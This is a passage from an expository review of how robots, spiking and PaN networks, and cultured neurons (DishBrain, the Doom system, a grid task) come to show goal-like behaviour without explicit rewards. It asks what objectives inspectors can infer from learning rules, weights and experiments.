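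The same article describes a physical robot arm with nine artificial muscles and a ball joint at the shoulder. With a pendulum attached, the arm moved in a circle. With a half-filled bottle, it shook, mainly along the bottle's axis when the bottle was upright. It turned a wheel when its tip was connected to one, and with a brush it wiped a table.

Most of this evidence is videos with descriptions. Der and Martius recorded the hexapod's footfalls and the eigenvalues in the comparison of rules, but they don't say how many humanoid runs they made or how many ended in crawling. *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots* (Der and Martius, 2017) adds measurements of the arm's rhythms, including the timing between sensor and motor signals. These measurements can show that a movement is regular, but not how often new runs would produce it.

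### What the designers supplied

Der and Martius say they specified no purpose or goal. That is true of the update rule, but several other choices affected what the robots did.

Der and Martius attribute the humanoid's preference for crawling forwards to its body, because on hands and knees its lower legs make backward movement harder. The body also narrows an enormous search for possible movements. If each of 18 motors received 50 commands a second, each chosen from only five options, there would be 5⁹⁰⁰ possible one-second movements. Random trials could never cover them, whereas DEP amplifies movements that the body is already making. In Der's *In Search for the Neural Mechanisms of Individual Development*, a simulated snake robot lost its rolling or crawling pattern soon after Der switched off gravity. Birrell and colleagues add that passive walkers, which have no plasticity, can also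 move realistically, and they ask how anyone could separate the contributions of the rule, the body and the surroundings.

The inverse model, M, mattered more in the hexapod's walking. Without guidance, the hexapod usually swayed or jumped on the spot. Der and Martius then gave it delayed copies of 12 sensor readings and added connections to M by hand. One version of M linked each leg's delayed forward-and-back movement to its lifting, and used four negative entries to make neighbouring legs on each side swing in opposite directions. The robot walked within seconds. After it got stuck and broke free, it switched to the tripod gait common in insects, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing.

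In a control experiment described in the supplement, Der and Martius held the hexapod in the air, moved its joints for 15 minutes and let it learn M from the results. With this M, the hexapod behaved much as it did with the simple one-to-one version, and the walking patterns appeared once Der and Martius added their guidance. The guidance specified some of the coordination that makes up walking, but not a whole gait, since several gaits developed under the same M.

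Der and Martius also chose the settings, using a κ of 1.4 for crawling, 2.2 for the hexapod and 0.96 for the humanoid at the wheel, and values of τ from 0.4 to 4 seconds. For the hexapod's gaits, τ is 0.4 seconds in the preprint and 0.7 in the supplement. For the arm, they advised raising κ until movement begins. Two or three numbers can't encode a crawl, but choosing them this way selects for a robot that stays active. For the 2017 arm experiments, they also changed the rule's normalisation, which avoided pauses in the movement.

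In some demonstrations, people helped the arm directly. It turned its wheel after an experimenter tightened the connection and gave it a push, and it wiped by itself after someone guided the brush by hand. In another simulation, two humanoids received each other's joint angles and moved in unison within seconds. But in the learning signal, the designers had added each joint's movement to that of the partner's matching joint, so they had supplied the correspondence between the two bodies, which is a large part of what imitation requires.

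### An objective that rest would satisfy

Der and Martius themselves point out that DEP can be derived from an objective. Let δ = Mẋ′ − ẏ, the difference between the motor changes inferred from the body's response and those the network actually commanded. For small movements ẏ = Cẋ, and moving C down the slope of half the squared length of δ gives

change in C = Mẋ′ẋᵀ − Cẋẋᵀ

Here ẋᵀ is ẋ written as a row, so ẋẋᵀ is a table of products of joint speeds. If the speeds are uncorrelated and equally large on average, this table becomes the identity matrix in suitable units. The right-hand side is then Mẋ′ẋᵀ − C, which is the DEP rule.

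This makes the squared error a candidate implicit objective, though a weak one. The derivation holds ẋ′ fixed, but in a closed loop a change in C also changes what the body does next, so the error need not fall. A motionless robot has zero error, so the objective can't explain why the robots move. To explain that, an inspector would still need to know about the gain, which makes rest unstable.

### Storing and selecting behaviours

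Der and Martius saved snapshots of the weights during different movements and later ran the robots with those weights fixed. In most cases the behaviour returned without any learning. Seven snapshots reproduced all the gaits the hexapod had shown, and switching between snapshots changed its gait smoothly. Some switches, especially from rest, needed a push.

Pinneri and Martius (2018), in *Systematic self-exploration of behaviors for robots in a dynamical systems framework*, added a "repelling potential" to move the system from one behaviour to the next. They report that a hexapod learned to move about in 50 different ways in 30 minutes, although this number depends on how different two movements must be to count separately. The paper also included a map of a two-neuron system, which showed broad regions of starting values leading to the same behaviour. Birrell and colleagues found that the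 code for this map had accidentally reset the weights to zero at the second time step. With the error corrected, the system had the same final behaviours, but the regions disappeared.

Birrell and colleagues then used the two-neuron system to drive a simulated arm. For each task, they tried starting weight matrices until one worked, up to a limit of 4,096. The arm came within a centimetre of its target in all 100 reaching trials and drew a circle of the required radius in all 25 circle trials. The network's rule contains no target. The search supplied the objective by choosing the starting weights, which someone who watched only a successful run would not see.

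Other projects use DEP to generate movements for further learning. The University of Tübingen describes SUBMODES, a system that builds a repertoire of behaviours by training internal models to predict the motor commands and sensations of each one. *DEP-RL* (2022) combines DEP with reinforcement learning, which adds an explicit reward. The paper also warns that small disturbances can determine which behaviour DEP reaches.

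Recent robots with Hebbian controllers often have an objective outside the local rule. The network in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025) was trained with a reward function before it controlled the walking of a real robot modelled on a dung beetle. In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026) gave every connection its own learning rule with five adjustable numbers, which an evolutionary algorithm tuned to improve a movement score. On a simulated two-legged runner, their best version averaged 7,394 points over 16 repetitions, compared with 3,497 for an evolved network with fixed weights and a similar number of parameters.

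Dittrich and colleagues also froze the weights during a run. The score fell sharply in a version that updated its weights at every step, but only slightly in one with slower updates based on averaged activity. An inspector can use this test to find out whether a snapshot of the weights is enough to reproduce the behaviour or whether the weights must keep changing.

### Reading the weights, and reading intentions

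A DEP controller is small enough to analyse directly. The 30° matrix has the eigenvalues 0.87 ± 0.5i. A complex pair like this indicates a rotation, which here repeats every 12 steps. Individual weights can also be informative. When Der dropped a hexapod so that all six feet landed at once, it began to hop, and the weights linking its six vertical shoulder joints all settled near 0.2, which shows that the legs rise and fall together. Each joint's motor then received about 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 times the legs' shared movement, enough to amplify it.

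These readings depend on the body. If an engineer puts the 30° matrix into a robot whose second motor turns its joint the opposite way, the second row of the combined matrix changes sign, and the matrix's eigenvalues become 1 and −1. One combination of joint angles then stays fixed and another reverses at every step, so the vector of joint angles no longer rotates. An inspector who has only C can't tell which of these movements the robot will make.

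Der and Martius describe a simulation in which one humanoid seems to beat another, which later seems to take revenge by hitting the first on the head. They warn that people watching are tempted to see intentions here, although nobody put any into the robots and none can be found in their controllers. They sometimes encourage the same mistake themselves, as when they write that a robot "discovers" how a crank moves.

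Changing the surroundings is a better test of whether the robot has a goal. When an external force reversed the wheel, the robot soon began to keep it turning in the new direction, so it was not trying to maintain the original one. Steady turning developed only with a wheel heavy enough for its momentum to push back on the arms, which suggests that the robot was not seeking rotation in general either.

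## Simulated networks that learn to stop or to seek stimulation

Der and Martius's robots kept moving without working towards any particular outcome. Two other kinds of simulated network come to favour an outcome, also without a reward. Spiking networks with STDP can learn to stop the stimulation they receive, while networks called PaN usually learn to obtain more of it. Neither learning rule defines stimulation as good or bad.

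### Living neurons and a stimulus that stops

Research on networks that learn to stop stimulation began as an attempt to explain an experiment with living cells. In *Learning in Networks of Cortical Neurons*, Shahaf and Marom (2001) stimulated one spot in a dish of rat neurons with an electrical pulse every one to three seconds. They chose a response in advance, such as extra spikes at another spot about 50 milliseconds after a pulse. When the response appeared, they stopped the pulses for five minutes, then resumed them. After repeated cycles, the pulses evoked the response directly.

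In Marom and Shahaf's explanation, stimulation keeps changing a network's connections, and removing it leaves them as they are. Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017), in *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, considered this incomplete because it doesn't explain why the network needs many cycles if a pause preserves a good set of connections, or why the next round of pulses doesn't undo the progress. They proposed that STDP produces the learning by strengthening connections whose activity ends a stimulus and weakening those whose activity starts one.

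### How the timing of spikes produces avoidance

Suppose a stimulus makes an input neuron fire every 10 milliseconds, and an output neuron fires midway between two of these spikes. In the 2017 model, the largest weight change is 0.1 and the time constant is 20 milliseconds. The input spike 5 milliseconds before the output spike therefore strengthens the connection by about 0.08, and the one 5 milliseconds after the output spike weakens it by the same amount, so the connection's strength does not change overall.

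If the output spike switches the stimulus off, no input spike follows it and the connection keeps its gain of 0.08. If the output spike switches a stimulus on, an input spike follows it but none precedes it, so the connection loses 0.08. In both cases, the change depends only on the timing of the two neurons' spikes.

Real timing is less even than this, because an input spike helps to trigger the output spike and so tends to come shortly before it. If one input spike comes 2 milliseconds before the output spike and the next comes 8 milliseconds after it, the connection gains about 0.02 even if the stimulus continues. Sinapayen and colleagues saw this drift in their simulations, where strongly stimulated neurons strengthened their outgoing connections by default.

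The STDP explanation fits the simulations better than it fits the living cells. Shahaf and Marom's pulses were at least a second apart, so the next pulse would have come about 950 milliseconds after the response. That is far too late for STDP, so stopping the pulses would have made almost no difference to the direct pairing of spikes. Sinapayen and colleagues list this lower frequency among the important differences from their model, which stimulates the network 1,000 times a second. To explain the living cells' behaviour, STDP would have to be combined with a longer-lasting process, perhaps activity circulating in the network between pulses.

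### From three neurons to a hundred

The smallest network in the 2017 paper has an input neuron, a hidden neuron and an output neuron, all connected to one another. When a spike in the output neuron stopped the stimulus, the direct connection from input to output grew fastest, even when it started with a lower weight. When that connection was held at zero, the network strengthened the route through the hidden neuron instead. When an output spike started the stimulus, the direct connection shrank.

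Sinapayen and colleagues then simulated 100 neurons, 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory. They stimulated ten of the neurons and monitored two output zones, A and B, of ten neurons each. The stimulus stopped when at least four neurons in A and fewer than four in B fired in the same millisecond, or after ten seconds without success. It resumed one or two seconds later. Of 20 networks, 18 learned to produce the pattern reliably within four seconds, and their average response time after learning was 0.39 seconds. Without any stimulation, none succeeded. This control shows that stimulation matters, but it does not test whether the timing of the stimulation matters.

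The 90% success rate is also misleading. Zone B was supposed to stay quiet, but both zones increased their firing equally and fired at different moments. This satisfied the stopping condition because the condition applied to a single millisecond. Sinapayen and colleagues discovered this by measuring firing rates, which the success rate does not include.

The designers blamed bursts, in which the whole network fires at once and STDP can't separate one neuron's contribution from another's. To reduce bursts, they gave each neuron fewer connections and more noise. They also added a second condition, in which any spike in zone B triggered 10 milliseconds of stimulation to most of the network. With these changes, zone A's firing rate rose and zone B's fell. Under the stopping condition alone, the two zones' average rates had remained equal, although one zone or the other became dominant in individual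 networks. The plasticity rule was the same in both versions, so changing what triggered the stimulus had quieted zone B.

### A robot that learns to leave walls

In the last experiment of the 2017 paper, a simulated robot drives around a square arena 1,000 pixels wide. Two sensors detect walls up to 80 pixels away and stimulate the network more strongly as the robot gets closer. Each spike in one output zone turns the robot 30° left, and each spike in the other turns it 30° right. Turning away from a wall therefore ends the stimulation.

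Sinapayen and colleagues compared this closed loop with two controls in which the stimulation had nothing to do with the walls:

| Stimulation | Time within 80 pixels of a wall at the end |
|---|---|
| From the wall sensors | 43% |
| Constant and strong | 64% |
| Unrelated to walls, same average amount as with the sensors | over 80% |

The controls show that strong stimulation by itself makes the robot turn at random, which sometimes gets it away from walls. To do better, the robot needs stimulation that depends on its position. The robot with working sensors did better even though, after 400 seconds, it had received about a tenth as much stimulation as the one with a constant supply.

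The result is still modest. The 80-pixel border takes up about 29% of the arena, so a robot that spent equal time everywhere would be near a wall less often than the trained one. Making the sensors more sensitive helped only up to a point. Sinapayen and colleagues suggest that corners may be responsible, because turning away from one wall can bring the robot up against another, so the same movement can either end the stimulus or start it.

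The rule has no term for walls. If an engineer reversed the sensors to stimulate the network in open space, then by the same account the robot would stay near walls. Reducing stimulation is a reasonable candidate for an implicit objective of the network in its closed loop, although nobody has proved that learning steadily reduces it. The designer imposes an objective from outside by choosing what triggers stimulation, and this choice determines the task.

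### When the network can't end the stimulus

Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues (2020) returned to living cells in *Neural Autopoiesis*, using cultures of only 47 to 110 rat neurons. When a virtual robot came near a wall, the apparatus sent pulses to selected input neurons. If more than five of ten selected output neurons fired soon after a pulse, the robot turned round and the pulses stopped. The experimenters had chosen output neurons that at first responded too weakly to turn the robot. Over ten encounters with the wall, the average time to turn fell quickly and stayed low. When the pulses stopped at random instead, the average time did not settle.

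In the cultures with random stopping, each pulse evoked fewer spikes in the rest of the network by the last five minutes than at the start, while the input neurons responded about as strongly as before. This suggests that the connections leading away from the input neurons had weakened. In a harder task, cultures steered a real wheeled robot and learned to avoid walls in two of five experiments. The same decline in evoked spikes appeared in the other three.

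The reported statistics overstate the evidence for this decline. Masumori and colleagues used a signed-rank test on the three failures and report a p-value of 0.023, but that test can't give a p-value below 0.125 for three pairs of measurements. They either treated something smaller than a whole experiment as a separate data point or made a mistake.

In simulations, whether the decline appeared depended on the exact shape of the STDP curve. When strengthening and weakening were equally strong, connections from the input neurons grew whether or not the network could end the stimulus. When weakening was 10% stronger at its peak and had a time constant of 24 milliseconds instead of 20, they grew in networks that could end the stimulus and shrank in those that could not. In the earlier example, with the largest strengthening set at 1, this curve adds about 0.8 to the weight for the input spike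 5 milliseconds before the output spike and removes about 0.9 for the one 5 milliseconds after it. The connection therefore weakens slightly each time if the stimulus continues, but keeps the full gain if the stimulus stops. When weakening was stronger still, nearly all the connections disappeared and the networks learned nothing.

Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation differs from the cultures here too. In their analysis of two neurons, this effect requires at least about 20 input spikes a second, but the cultures received about one pulse a second. They also interpret the weakening as the network drawing a boundary between "self" and "non-self", but the measurements show only that the response to an uncontrollable input declined.

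### PaN: prediction with noise

Sinapayen and colleagues point out that a network that avoids stimulation could end up cutting off all its input. Theories in which brains minimise prediction errors face a similar difficulty, the dark-room problem, because a dark room where nothing happens is the easiest place to predict. In *Neuron-level Prediction and Noise can Implement Flexible Reward-Seeking Behavior* (2024), Li, Brenner and colleagues propose that noise inside the network can solve this problem. Their model, PaN (for "prediction and noise"), comes from the Harvard laboratories of Gabriel Kreiman and Sharad Ramanathan. Harvard's record of the paper lists only a preprint, which had not passed peer review.

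The smallest PaN network has two neurons with activities x₀ and x₁, joined by a weight W. The first neuron receives a signal s from the surroundings, and the second determines the action. If x₁ is positive, the network takes action 1 and the signal is 0.5. Otherwise it takes action 0 and the signal is zero. Li (2024), in *Adding to and building up very small nervous systems*, a doctoral thesis, gives the prediction error as

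E = ½(s − x₀)² + ½(x₁ − W·x₀)²

At every step, the activities and the weight each move a little way down the slope of E, and the simulation adds random noise to all of them. The average change in the weight is proportional to

x₀·(x₁ − W·x₀)

which uses only the activities of the two neurons and the weight between them.

E is a loss, so PaN has an explicit objective. Li and colleagues acknowledge the loss but stress that it is internal to the network and doesn't score what the network achieves in its surroundings. The updates treat s as fixed, but the network's action determines s, so E can rise when the action changes.

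The loss, E, doesn't explain why the network seeks a signal. E is zero when the signal is zero and both neurons are silent, but it is also zero when the signal is 0.5, x₀ is 0.5 and x₁ is half of W. The formula alone therefore gives an inspector no reason to expect one state over the other.

The network needs noise to favour the signalled action. Without a signal, both activities fall towards zero, where x₁ is on the border between the two actions and even slight noise can change the choice. With a signal and a weight of 1, x₁ settles near 0.5, and small fluctuations rarely push it below zero. The network therefore leaves action 0 much more easily than action 1 and spends most of its time on action 1. In Li's simulations, networks without noise stayed with whichever action they happened to settle on, while networks at the best noise level chose the signalled action 95.7% of the time.

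### Why PaN favours large signals

Li and colleagues next tested a larger network with 30 hidden neurons and six possible actions, whose signals increased in equal steps. Over 25 runs, the networks learned to choose the action with the largest signal, rather than just any action with a signal above zero.

Li and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation for this but do not prove it. To keep choosing the same action, the network needs an output far from the threshold where its choice would change. A larger input can produce the same output with a smaller weight. For example, an output of 0.5 requires a weight of 1 if the input is 0.5, but only 0.5 if the input is 1. Smaller weights pass on less of the noise in the input neuron, so a large signal allows a stable choice with less prediction error. Consistent with this explanation, the weights shrank during learning.

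The same rule can produce the opposite tendency. Li found that networks avoided the signal when there was strong noise in the weights and none in the activities. Under these conditions, the two-neuron network chose the signalled action only 5.9% of the time. Because a weight multiplies its input, noise in the weight affects the output only when there is an input. While the signal is on, a drifting weight can push the output below zero and end the signal. Once the signal is off, the noise no longer reaches the output, and the network stays where it is. An inspector who knows the complete rule and wiring therefore still needs to know the noise levels to tell whether a PaN network will seek or avoid signals.

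Nothing in the rule makes the signal a reward, although Li and colleagues call it one. An engineer could connect the same input to a damage sensor, and at the usual noise levels the rule would favour actions that caused more damage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how PaN could represent something harmful.

### Searching a landscape

In an open-field task, a PaN network moves in four directions over a landscape with several peaks of value. Its input is the change in value since its last position. Of 1,000 simulated agents, 908 spent more than a tenth of the trial in each of at least three quadrants, and the agents as a group spent more time in higher-value regions. When a peak switched between two places every 50,000 steps, the agents gathered around its current location.

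Li and colleagues present the wide search as evidence that the agents don't get stuck on one peak, but their choice of input may have contributed to this. An agent at the top of a peak receives nothing for staying there and a negative signal for stepping down, so it can't keep getting the signal that PaN favours by staying at the top. An agent whose input was the value itself might have stayed longer on the first peak it found. An inspector would need to run that version to separate the effect of the rule from that of the input.

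### What one seed shows about another

Li and colleagues simulated a network with three actions 500 times, each time with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the noise. Two of the actions each sent a signal to a separate input neuron, and the third sent none. The networks avoided the third action but differed in how they divided their time between the other two. Some chose one almost exclusively for long periods, while others switched often. Across all seeds, the networks used the two actions about equally.

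A single seed is thus a fair guide to the networks' shared tendency to avoid the action without a signal, but it is almost no help in predicting which of the other actions another seed will favour. Even five seeds that all favour the same action would be weak evidence of a general bias, since five fair coin tosses all land the same way once in 16 attempts on average. An inspector also has to watch each network for long enough to see whether its preference changes during the run.

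An average over many networks can mislead as much as a single run. Averaged over the 500 seeds, the networks seem to have no preference between two actions, which misdescribes any network that chose the same action for most of its run. Similarly, the two output zones in Sinapayen and colleagues' networks had equal average firing rates under the stopping condition, although one zone dominated in individual networks.

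Li and colleagues traced some of the variation to particular starting weights and noise sequences, each of which biased a network's preference. The wiring also had an effect, because an action was more likely to win if its input neuron had more connections to the hidden layer. They could also create a strong preference by changing the learning rates whenever the network chose a particular action. An inspector could therefore predict some preferences from the wiring diagram and the learning rates, but would need the random seed to reproduce the rest.

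### Changing the feedback

In the two-neuron network, a weight of 1 means that a positive input produces a positive output, and therefore action 1. An experimenter can't tell from the weight that action 1 causes the input, because that connection runs through the surroundings. If the experimenter makes action 0 produce the signal instead, the same weight turns each signal into a switch to action 1, away from the signal. The network can hold action 0 only after the weight becomes negative.

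Li and colleagues made such a change in the six-action task by reversing the signals a third of the way through one set of runs, so that the best action became the worst. The networks gradually learned to choose the new best action. A network that always chose the same action would have looked the same before the reversal, but it would not have switched afterwards.

The wall-avoiding robot needs the same kind of test. A strong connection from the left sensor to the neurons that turn the robot right could result from learning to avoid walls, or from the general strengthening that heavy stimulation produces. The weight alone can't show which, but the runs with constant stimulation can, because they stimulate the network regardless of the robot's position.

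These tests also change the network, because it keeps learning during them. With a simulation, the inspector can save a copy first, then alter the feedback for one copy and leave the other alone, or freeze the weights to separate what the network has already learned from what it learns during the test. The inspector cannot copy a culture of living neurons, so each test starts from the state in which the previous test left the culture.

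## Living neurons that play games: DishBrain and its successors

In experiments by Masumori and colleagues, cultured neurons learned to stop the pulses they were receiving by turning a robot away from a wall. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, has tried to teach cultures harder tasks by sending different pulses after success and failure. Nobody designed these neurons' plasticity rules, but a program scores their performance and selects the pulses, so their surroundings contain an objective.

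### A culture connected to Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, which connects cultured neurons to a simple version of the video game Pong. The player moves a paddle up and down one wall of a court to return a bouncing ball. The researchers placed about 800,000 neurons from mouse embryos, or about a million grown from human stem cells, on a chip with some 26,000 electrodes.

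Eight electrodes in a "sensory" area signalled the ball's position. The active electrode indicated the ball's height relative to the paddle. The pulse rate indicated the ball's distance, rising from 4 per second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall.

The program moved the paddle by counting spikes in two "motor" regions every 10 milliseconds. More activity in one region moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. Because cultures rarely grow evenly, the program rescaled each region's activity towards a common level.

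The feedback depended on the result:

- After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second, and the game continued.
- After a miss, pulses of twice the voltage arrived at random electrodes and random times for four seconds, at a rate of 5 per second. After a four-second pause, the ball restarted in a random direction.

### How much the cultures improved

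Kagan and colleagues scored each 20-minute session by the average number of hits per rally. They compared the cultures with three controls: chips without cells, resting cultures that moved the paddle but received no pulses, and a simulated paddle that moved at random. Every rally ends in one miss, so an average of h hits per rally means the player returned about h/(h + 1) of the balls.

| Group | Sessions | Hits per rally, first 5 minutes | Hits per rally, last 15 minutes | Balls returned |
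|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons (11 cultures) | 138 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 40%, then 53% |
| Mouse neurons (9 cultures) | 101 | 0.78 | 1.02 | 44%, then 50% |
| No cells (6 chips) | 80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 47% throughout |
| Resting cultures (20) | 42 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 43%, then 45% |
| Random paddle (3 seeds) | 38 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 45%, then 44% |

The human neurons improved most, but they started well below the chips without cells, and nearly half of their gain only made up that deficit. The improvement also didn't reliably last from one day to the next. Kagan and colleagues say the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

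The main statistical tests treat all 399 sessions as independent, although the 239 sessions of play came from only 20 cultures. If sessions from the same culture tend to resemble each other, the very small p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

In a second experiment, with 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues varied the feedback. One group of cultures received the usual pulses. A second received silence after a miss and no special pulses after a hit. For a third, a missed ball bounced off the wall and the game carried on. After the first five minutes, hits per rally were above the cultures' resting scores by 43% in the first group, 21% in the second and 8% in the third. Only the usual feedback produced a significant rise during the session.

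These percentages should be compared with a baseline above zero, because in a related test, chips with kidney cells, which don't produce spikes, scored 19% above rest, and chips without cells scored 14% above it. Neurons given silent feedback therefore did little better than chips that couldn't learn. The chips without neurons may have scored above rest because the program counted some of its own pulses as spikes, a problem that Kagan and colleagues had found in a pilot study and tried to fix.

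### The free-energy account

Kagan and colleagues chose the feedback on the basis of the free-energy principle, a theory of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who is one of the paper's authors. It holds that any self-organising system that remains distinct from its surroundings tends to minimise a quantity called variational free energy. This quantity is an upper limit on surprise, which measures how improbable an input is under the system's internal model:

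surprise = −log₂(probability of the input)

A pulse equally likely to arrive at any of eight electrodes has a surprise of 3 bits, while one that always arrives at all eight has a surprise of zero. A system can reduce surprise by improving its model or by acting so that its inputs match its predictions. Since no model can predict random pulses, a culture could reduce their surprise only by hitting the ball to avoid them.

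Free energy would then be an implicit objective of the culture. Kagan and colleagues couldn't measure it directly, so they used the entropy of the cells' spikes, a measure of how unpredictable the firing is. As they had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after random pulses. But entropy per spike rose even more after silence, although the cultures learned less from silence. The researchers call the results supportive but inconclusive.

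Entropy per spike is also a poor measure of surprise because it depends on the firing rate. If the chance of a spike in each tenth of a second falls from 10% to 5%, entropy per spike rises by about 22%. A culture that only fires less often when the pulses stop would therefore show higher surprise on this measure.

The neuroscientist Takuya Isomura said in Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong* that it wasn't clear whether the neurons were making their surroundings predictable or responding to some other aspect of the signals. The pulses after a hit and after a miss differ in voltage, rate, duration and synchrony as well as predictability, so any of these differences could have produced the learning.

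Kagan and colleagues themselves mention a Hebbian alternative. Fast, synchronous pulses after a hit could stabilise the connections that had just been active, while random pulses after a miss could disrupt them. This would need no internal model of the game. Stimulation avoidance fits the results less well. With silent feedback, a miss stops the pulses, so cultures that avoid stimulation should learn to miss, yet those cultures did not do worse than cultures without feedback.

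To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter could keep the voltage, rate and duration of the pulses after a miss the same and vary only whether their pattern repeats. Another useful control would be to deliver the same feedback at times unrelated to hits and misses. Kagan and colleagues list stimulation decoupled from the game as future work.

### The dispute over the 2022 claims

The 2022 paper called the cultures' behaviour "sentient", meaning responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with 30 signatories. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. They denied overselling the work and defended "sentience" as an established technical term in the free-energy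 literature. They conceded that their introduction had omitted earlier studies that the letter identified, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

The word has little bearing on whether the cultures learned, because a culture could meet this definition by adapting to its inputs without getting any better at Pong. The missing studies matter more, because the 2022 paper claimed to be the first to establish goal-directed behaviour of this kind in a dish. Steve Potter's group had reported learning and goal-directed behaviour in cultured rat neurons in 2008, according to Scientific American, and *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) traces feedback-driven learning in cultures back to Shahaf and Marom. The reply doesn't discuss rally lengths or controls, so it adds no evidence about learning.

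### The comparison with learning algorithms

*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2024) compared the cultures with DQN, A2C and PPO, three standard algorithms that train a network to increase a reward. The cultures played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so each algorithm got 70. The researchers tested the algorithms with three forms of input, including one that resembled the eight positions and variable pulse rate used for the cultures. The cultures made more hits per rally than any algorithm, and only their rallies became significantly longer.

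All three algorithms learned the game when given image input and 11,000 rallies. At the cultures' pace, that many rallies would take about 52 hours, but a computer can run a simulated game much faster. Limiting an algorithm to the number of rallies the cells play in 20 minutes therefore removes one of its main advantages. The limit would make more sense for a robot in a physical environment, which can't be sped up.

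The comparison favours the cells in other ways too. Each algorithm started from new random weights, whereas the cultures played repeated sessions, although they seemed to retain little between sessions. Khajehnejad and colleagues emphasise relative improvement, which looks larger for the human neurons because they started so badly. The results support only the claim that these cultures improved more than these algorithms did over about 70 rallies.

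### Doom and the software around the cells

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of human neurons on its commercial device, the CL1, playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game with monsters and three-dimensional corridors. In PC Gamer's *A petri dish of human neurons has learned to play Doom*, Kagan compares the neurons to a beginner and says they "die a lot" but are learning.

The Doom system includes conventional software that learns. According to DOOM Neuron's *PPO training*, an encoder learns which pulses to send to the culture, and a decoder maps the resulting spikes to game actions. PPO trains this system to increase a reward, so it has an explicit objective regardless of what the cells do.

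Sean Cole, the independent researcher who built the system, warned that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it may learn to choose the actions itself (Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*). He responds in *doom-neuron* that the video used a simple linear decoder with no bias term. He reports that the system learned nothing when he replaced the spikes with zeros or random numbers, and he concludes that the cells do the learning.

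That conclusion goes too far. A linear decoder with no bias scores each action by a weighted sum of spike counts, so if every count is zero, every score is zero whatever the weights, and the decoder can't learn. It can't learn to play from random numbers either, because they carry no information about the game. These tests show that the software needs a signal from the culture, but a culture whose connections never changed could supply one. Suppose the neurons near a certain electrode always fire when it pulses. The encoder could learn to use that electrode when a monster appears on the left, and the decoder could learn to turn left when those neurons fire. Replacing the spikes would then ruin the play even though the software had done all the learning.

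Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, tested whether the software alone produced the gameplay by using Cole's options to replace the spikes with noise or silence. Repeating these tests can't show whether a culture learns or only passes on a signal.

Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the combined system outperformed the algorithm on its own, which suggests that the cells contributed something. What this result means depends on what the algorithm received in place of spikes. If it received noise, it had no information about the game. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, by cognitivewonderland, suggests that the software might have played better without the cells.

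A better test would freeze the encoder and decoder partway through training and see whether play still improved. Another would replace the culture with a simulated network whose connections never change. Until someone reports such a test, there is good reason to think the software learned Doom, but no clear evidence that the cells did.

### The search through 1,296 encodings

Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute avoided this ambiguity in a simpler task. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) kept the encoder, decoder and feedback rules fixed during each trial, so the software could not learn. The culture controlled an agent on a six-by-six grid, and the agent gained points for reaching food and lost points for hitting walls.

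A simulated odour gave one of three signals: the food was ahead, to the left, or either to the right or behind. The program converted the signal into a pulse rate and delivered it to electrodes in the middle of the culture. Three surrounding regions stood for moving forward, turning left and turning right, and the region with the largest increase over its usual activity determined the action. To play well, the culture had to respond to different pulse rates with activity in different regions. It received regular bursts after steps that earned a positive reward and random pulses after all other steps.

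Zhou and colleagues varied six settings: the lowest and highest pulse rates, the strength and width of the pulses, and two settings for the speed of the game. This gave 1,296 combinations, which they tested on 26 cultures over more than 4,000 hours. They selected 64 combinations for further tests with other cultures and ended with 12 that consistently beat the baselines.

The later tests matter because a search this large will find some top performers by chance. In the first stage, a trial counted as a top performer if it scored above 99% of trials with simulated random spikes. If each of the 1,296 combinations were useless and tried once, about 13 would still pass.

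Zhou and colleagues then measured how often the culture produced the correct action, which would happen 33% of the time by chance. In the best 1% of results, the rates over five short episodes were 39%, 33%, 36%, 39% and 53%. In the worst 1%, the rate fell from 21% to 16%. Chips without cells stayed at 10% or below, and reassigning the motor regions to different actions removed the upward trend on average.

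Choosing the best results afterwards will make them look good even if the players are guessing. It wouldn't by itself make performance rise from one episode to the next, so the rise is better evidence of learning than the final score. But most of the rise came in the last episode. When Zhou and colleagues swapped only the left and right regions in the recordings, the rate still rose from 33% to 41%, so the cultures had learned more about when to move forward than about which way to turn.

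The best configurations scored 1.18 and 1.25 times as high as DQN in two versions of the task when DQN was given the same number of steps. The researchers had tried about 9,500 settings for DQN. It needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up.

### Whether the search supplies the objective

The search supplies an objective from outside, because Zhou and colleagues defined a score, tried many ways of connecting the cells to the task and kept those that raised the score. Performance rose under the best configurations and fell under the worst, although both used the same kinds of cells. Plasticity alone therefore doesn't determine whether a culture improves at the task.

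The search can't fully explain the improvement, because its settings don't specify where the food is or what to do at each step. With the settings fixed, something in the culture still had to change for performance to improve. The score also directly affected the culture during the trials, since the reward determined which pulses it received after each step. Someone who inspected only the cells would miss both the feedback and the search.

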